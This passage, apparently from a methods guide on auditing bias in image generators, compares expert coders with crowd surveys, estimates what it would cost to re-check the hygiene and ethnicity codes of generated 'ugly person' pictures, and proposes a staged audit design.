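Training can make individual coders consistent without making them agree with each other. In *Validity of two subjective skin tone scales*, each of the three annotators rated a face much the same way the second time, but agreement between annotators was only moderate to low. If one coder assigns the same codes twice, that is therefore only weak evidence that other coders would assign them too.

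Auditors can help readers look for shared bias by publishing the attributes of the person who gave each answer. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023), which labeled how people in web pictures appear to others, collected several answers per picture and released the annotators' attributes without their names. Readers can then test whether an annotator's background predicts the answer. A team of four authors can't do this anonymously, because readers could identify individuals from their attributes, such as the only woman over 50.

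The two methods also need different protections against harm. Rastogi and colleagues hid each generated picture until the rater had read the prompt and chosen to view or skip the picture. A bias audit can also hide each picture at first, but it has to keep the prompt from respondents, as it does from coders, so the auditor could show the same general warning before every picture instead.

### Experts and crowds on the same pictures

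One audit of generated pictures used both an annotator and a survey, but the comparison between them is unusually hard to interpret. Yamani and Baslyman (2024) proposed a framework for testing whether image generators represent different groups fairly, and tried it on Stable Diffusion's pictures of people in six occupations. One annotator from the Middle East rated picture quality from 1 (extremely deformed) to 3 (photorealistic). The researchers also posted a questionnaire on social media, which 51 people answered. Respondents saw sets of five pictures of people of their own race and counted how many they would use in a project.

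For pictures of South Asian people, the annotator's average was 2.48 and the crowd's was 1.27. For pictures of Black people, the averages were close, at 2.73 and 2.60. The annotator and the crowd answered different questions, so the gap for South Asian people doesn't show that they saw the figures differently. Someone can find a picture realistic and still refuse to use it because the clothes are a cliché. The scales also differed. The crowd's average for Middle Eastern doctors was 3.10, which is impossible on a scale that ends at 3.

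The sample was also very small for most groups. Of the 51 respondents, 44 were Middle Eastern and three were South Asian. Yamani and Baslyman recommend having at least one annotator from each depicted group judge quality. This is sensible, but three South Asian respondents' answers to a different question are weak evidence for it.

Their second comparison shows that validating codes by correlation can miss differences in level. Middle Eastern respondents said whether the best picture in a set matched their own age and gender, and the researchers compared the results with scores for simulated people of random age and gender. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.94 across the six occupations, but the score for lawyers was 0.12 from the respondents and 0.46 from the simulation. The researchers attribute the respondents' lower scores partly to most of them being women, whom the generator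 rarely drew in these jobs. An auditor who reports shares needs the levels to match as well as the ranking.

*Towards Transparency in Dermatology Image Datasets with Skin Tone Annotations* (Groh, Harris and colleagues, 2022) has a much better-matched comparison. Crowds from two labeling companies, Scale AI and Centaur Labs, and three dermatologists rated the same 320 textbook photographs of skin conditions on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale of skin types. The dermatologists' ratings correlated with each other at 0.84 to 0.86, and the crowds' combined ratings correlated with the dermatologists' at 0.83 to 0.88. None of the differences was statistically significant.

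This doesn't mean that one crowd worker is as good as a dermatologist, because Scale AI collected at least 378 answers for every picture. When the researchers averaged smaller random sets of these answers, the average of three correlated at 0.74 with the first dermatologist's ratings, and the average of 12 at 0.84. Going from 12 to 24 answers raised the correlation by only about 0.02.

Correlation also doesn't detect a constant shift, such as a crowd rating every picture one type too light. Two dermatologists chose exactly the same type for 50% to 55% of the pictures, while the Centaur crowd matched a dermatologist on 38% to 43%. A systematic difference in how that crowd used the scale could explain why its correlations were high despite this lower agreement.

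The crowds did worse on pictures they disagreed about. In a larger collection, the two crowds differed by more than one type on 9% of the pictures. The researchers had the dermatologists judge 70 of these. The dermatologists' correlations with each other fell to between 0.59 and 0.66, and the crowds' correlations with the dermatologists fell to between 0.32 and 0.63. Only four of the 12 tests showed a significant difference, but the sample was small.

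Crowd workers sometimes caught the experts' mistakes too. They reported 12 of the textbook pictures because they were confident the first dermatologist's label was wrong. For five of these, the second dermatologist and both crowds agreed that the label was one type off.

For skin type, Groh and colleagues could reasonably use dermatologists as the standard. Centaur counted only the answers of workers who agreed with the reference labels at least 40% of the time. The company's app, which *Evaluating skin tone scales for dermatologic dataset labeling* also used, awards prizes to the most accurate users. An audit that wants to know whether its own coders are biased should neither screen respondents for accuracy nor reward them for it, because both would favor respondents who answer like the coders.

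In another well-matched test, described in Pew Research Center's *Crowdsourcing a video coding project*, trained student assistants and Amazon Mechanical Turk workers coded political television ads through the same interface. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha for two of the questions. The last column shows agreement between the combined answers of five workers and those of another five.

| Question | Assistants | Single workers | Groups of five workers |
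|---|---|---|---|
| Does the candidate appear in the ad? | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| How liberal or conservative does the candidate seem? | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Training helped most on the question that needed interpretation, where single workers were far less reliable than assistants. Groups of five assistants would presumably have been more reliable than groups of five workers, but they would have cost much more, since one assistant cost about $0.56 per ad and five workers together cost about $0.60. The workers were also faster and could have coded 2,000 ads five times each in about a week.

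*Online coders, open codebooks* (Winter, Hughes and Sanders, 2019), the journal article about the project, concludes that online workers, when combined, match trained assistants on reliability, validity and cost. Studies of text mostly reach the same conclusion about quality. *Coding Psychological Constructs in Text Using Mechanical Turk* (Tosti-Kharas and Conley, 2016) found that online workers were quick, cheap and about as reliable and accurate as expert raters. *Accurate, Fast, But Not Always Cheap*, which used 4,000 tweets about the 2016 US election, reached a similar conclusion about validity and efficiency but found crowds more expensive under most conditions.

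Experts and crowds differ more when the subject is bias. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups*, five safety experts and an average of 32 diverse raters judged each of about 1,000 generated pictures. For about a quarter of the pictures, most experts answered "safe" but the diverse raters' combined answer was "unsafe".

Part of this gap comes from the method. The experts chose between "safe", "unsafe" and "unsure", while the diverse raters scored harm to themselves and harm to others from 0 to 4. The researchers used the higher of each rater's two scores, which pushes the result toward "unsafe". The method can't explain the whole gap, because the diverse raters accepted some violent pictures that the experts had called unsafe.

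These studies suggest that a crowd can replace trained coders when the question is clear and the auditor combines enough answers, but none of them compared the two on the cleanliness or ethnicity of generated people. A crowd that agrees with the coders may share their bias, so an auditor who wants to test the coders' assumptions has to include people who probably don't share them.

### What a re-check of the "ugly person" pictures would cost

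Kwon and colleagues' study of ugliness would be a good candidate for such a test because all 624 pictures are online and anyone could show them to respondents. With 12 ratings per picture in each of five countries, a re-check would need 624 × 12 × 5 = 37,440 ratings for each trait. At ten seconds per rating, that is 104 hours of work. The table uses a wage of $12 an hour, the average that Naik and Nushi paid for their audit, and leaves out platform fees. It also shows the cost of 19 ratings per picture in each country, which is the safer number for a trait on which people lack a common standard.

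| Plan, for one trait | Ratings | Hours | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four coders, all 624 pictures | 2,496 | 7 | $83 |
| Five countries, 624 pictures, 12 ratings in each country | 37,440 | 104 | $1,248 |
| Five countries, 624 pictures, 19 ratings in each country | 59,280 | 165 | $1,976 |
| Five countries, 200 pictures, 12 ratings in each country | 12,000 | 33 | $400 |
| Five countries, 200 pictures, 19 ratings in each country | 19,000 | 53 | $633 |

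Real prices vary widely. *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms* (2020) paid 1.2 cents for each of about 520,000 ratings of artificial faces. Workers earned $10 to $15 an hour, which implies three to four seconds per rating. At 1.2 cents each, the 37,440 ratings would cost about $450. Rastogi and colleagues paid each person $22.50 for judging about 50 pictures, which took 37 minutes on average. That is about 45 cents and 44 seconds per picture, though people answered several questions about each one. At 45 cents per picture, showing pictures 37,440 times would cost almost $17,000.

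The ratings may not be the largest expense. Suppose each respondent spends two minutes rating 12 pictures and another three minutes on the consent form and instructions. The plan with 200 pictures and 12 ratings per country would need 200 people in each country. Their ratings would cost $400, but the time spent on the form and instructions would cost $600. Some answers will also be unusable. Rastogi and colleagues excluded about 9% of theirs because the raters seemed careless.

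The auditor should draw the 200 pictures as a stratified sample, taking a fixed number at random from each part of the study. The most important comparison is between Prompt A ("Draw an arrogant person") and Prompt C, which adds the context of ugliness. The auditor could therefore take six pictures per adjective from each of these and three from Prompt B, which uses the antonyms. With 13 adjectives this makes 195 pictures, and the other five could come from any prompt.

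The smaller plan is less precise. With 78 of the 208 Prompt A pictures, a share near 50% could differ by up to about 9 percentage points from what the same respondents would say about all 208. The margin for a difference between Prompts A and C is about 12 points. The sample can therefore confirm a large shift in hygiene but gives little information about individual adjectives.

### Which findings a survey could overturn

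Before paying for any of this, the auditor can work out how many codes would have to change to overturn each finding. The most robust finding is probably that people of color were rare under Prompt A. Kwon and colleagues counted 14 people of color and at least 120 White figures (ten or more for 12 of the 13 adjectives). If there were exactly 120, respondents would have to see 53 of them (44%) as people of color to make the two groups equal. If there were more, the percentage would be slightly higher. Viewers might disagree about which figures look Latin American or Middle Eastern, but probably not on that scale.

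The same finding is weaker for single adjectives. If ten of an adjective's 16 figures are White, recoding two of them removes the majority.

| Finding | What would overturn it | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| White figures far outnumber people of color under Prompt A | Viewers see at least 44% of the White figures as people of color | Low |
| Young adults among "arrogant" figures fall from 11 to 3 under Prompt C | Viewers see most of the older figures as young adults | Fairly low |
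| Every cruel, intolerant or selfish figure under Prompt C is White | Viewers see one of the 48 figures as a person of color | High |
| Men among "bitter" figures fall from 11 to 7 under Prompt C | A few different codes, or a new batch of pictures | High |
| Under Prompt C, most adjectives split almost evenly between average and unclean figures | Viewers draw the line for "unclean" elsewhere | High |

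Claims that contain "every" or "no" are easy to overturn. If viewers in another country had a 5% chance of recoding each of the 48 figures, the chance that all 48 would stay White would be 0.95^48, or about 9%. It would be safer to write that "almost all" of the figures were White.

The finding about "bitter" people has a different problem, which is its small sample. With only 15 or 16 figures per prompt, a fall from 11 men to 7 could easily be chance, even if everyone agreed about every figure. A survey can't fix this, so the money would be better spent on generating more pictures.

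A survey could change the study's hygiene results more than any of its other results. For the ten adjectives that split almost evenly under Prompt C, the authors coded about 80 of the 160 figures as unclean. Suppose 40 of the 80 are mild cases, such as people in torn but clean clothes. If viewers in one country consider these 40 average, the unclean share falls from 50% to 25%. Viewers in a stricter country might accept all 80 as unclean and add 40 that the authors coded as average, which would raise the share to 75%.

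At 75%, the paper's conclusion that dirt isn't essential to how generators depict ugliness would be much harder to defend. The increase from Prompt A to Prompt C is a more reliable finding, unless viewers or the four authors were stricter about the older faces under Prompt C.

A re-check with a small budget should therefore start with hygiene. It could add an ethnicity question for the figures that might look Latin American or Middle Eastern, but hardly needs one for all 624 pictures.

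### A staged design

An auditor starting a new study can combine the methods in three stages. First, the coders write the codebook and carry out a multiple-coder review, marking ambiguous cases.

Second, the auditor uses a survey to test the codes that the main claims depend on. The auditor writes each claim as one sentence, such as "Viewers in these five countries see more unclean figures when the prompt mentions ugliness", and drops questions that can't affect any claim. The survey should include pictures the coders disagreed on and a random sample of those they agreed on.

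Codes that the coders agreed on can also be wrong, because coders who share a bias will agree with one another. Suppose the coders disagreed on 150 of 624 pictures and agreed on 474, and the auditor surveys 100 from each group. Respondents reject the final code for 40% of the disputed pictures they see and 10% of the agreed ones. Across all 624 pictures, those rates imply about 60 wrong codes among the disputed pictures and 47 among the agreed ones. An auditor who surveyed only disputed pictures would miss almost half of the errors.

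Third, the coders go back to the pictures on which respondents disagreed with them or with each other and try to find out why. Comments help, but few people write them unless they have to. In *Insights on Disagreement Patterns*, only 8.4% of the ratings came with a comment. The auditor could require one comment per person.

In the same study, a rater objected that a picture "depicts Argentinians as living a stereotypically poor life". The rater might simply have clicked "unclean" if asked only about cleanliness.

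The third stage also gives the coders a chance to explain away results they dislike. If respondents in one country found the figures clean, the coders might decide that those respondents "misunderstood" the question. To prevent this, the auditor should finalize the survey results before the coders see them, and invite someone from that country to the discussion.

The work is manageable for 624 pictures and two traits. Four coders would need about 14 hours in total to code the pictures, not counting training and discussion. In a survey of 200 pictures with 12 ratings per country, the ratings would cost about $800, and recruitment, instructions, translation and fees would be extra.

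### When to skip the survey

A survey isn't worth its cost if no plausible result could change the audit's conclusion. If coders classify 95% of the figures as White and the audit claims only that most are White, a small check with a second team is enough. A small check is also enough for features that a clear rule can settle. In *Stereotypes and Smut*, the two annotators agreed perfectly on whether a picture contained a person, so asking 60 more people would have been pointless.

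Sometimes the auditor can't reach the right people. If the claim is about how Nigerian street vendors see pictures of themselves, 500 American crowd workers are no substitute for 20 vendors, and the larger sample could make the result look more trustworthy than it is. The auditor should interview the 20 vendors or limit the claim to what the coders saw.

The possible harm to respondents can also outweigh the benefit of a survey. If an audit has already found that a generator depicts people from one group with animal features, the developer has enough reason to fix it. Showing the pictures to hundreds of people from that group would only measure how insulting the pictures are.

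In less clear cases, the auditor can run a pilot. A pilot with 30 pictures and 20 respondents per picture in each of five countries would take 3,000 ratings, or about $100 in pay for the rating time. If respondents in all five countries mostly agree with the coders, even on the pictures most likely to divide them, the full survey will probably not change much. If respondents in one country call half of the "unclean" figures clean, the auditor needs the full survey before publishing a claim about hygiene.
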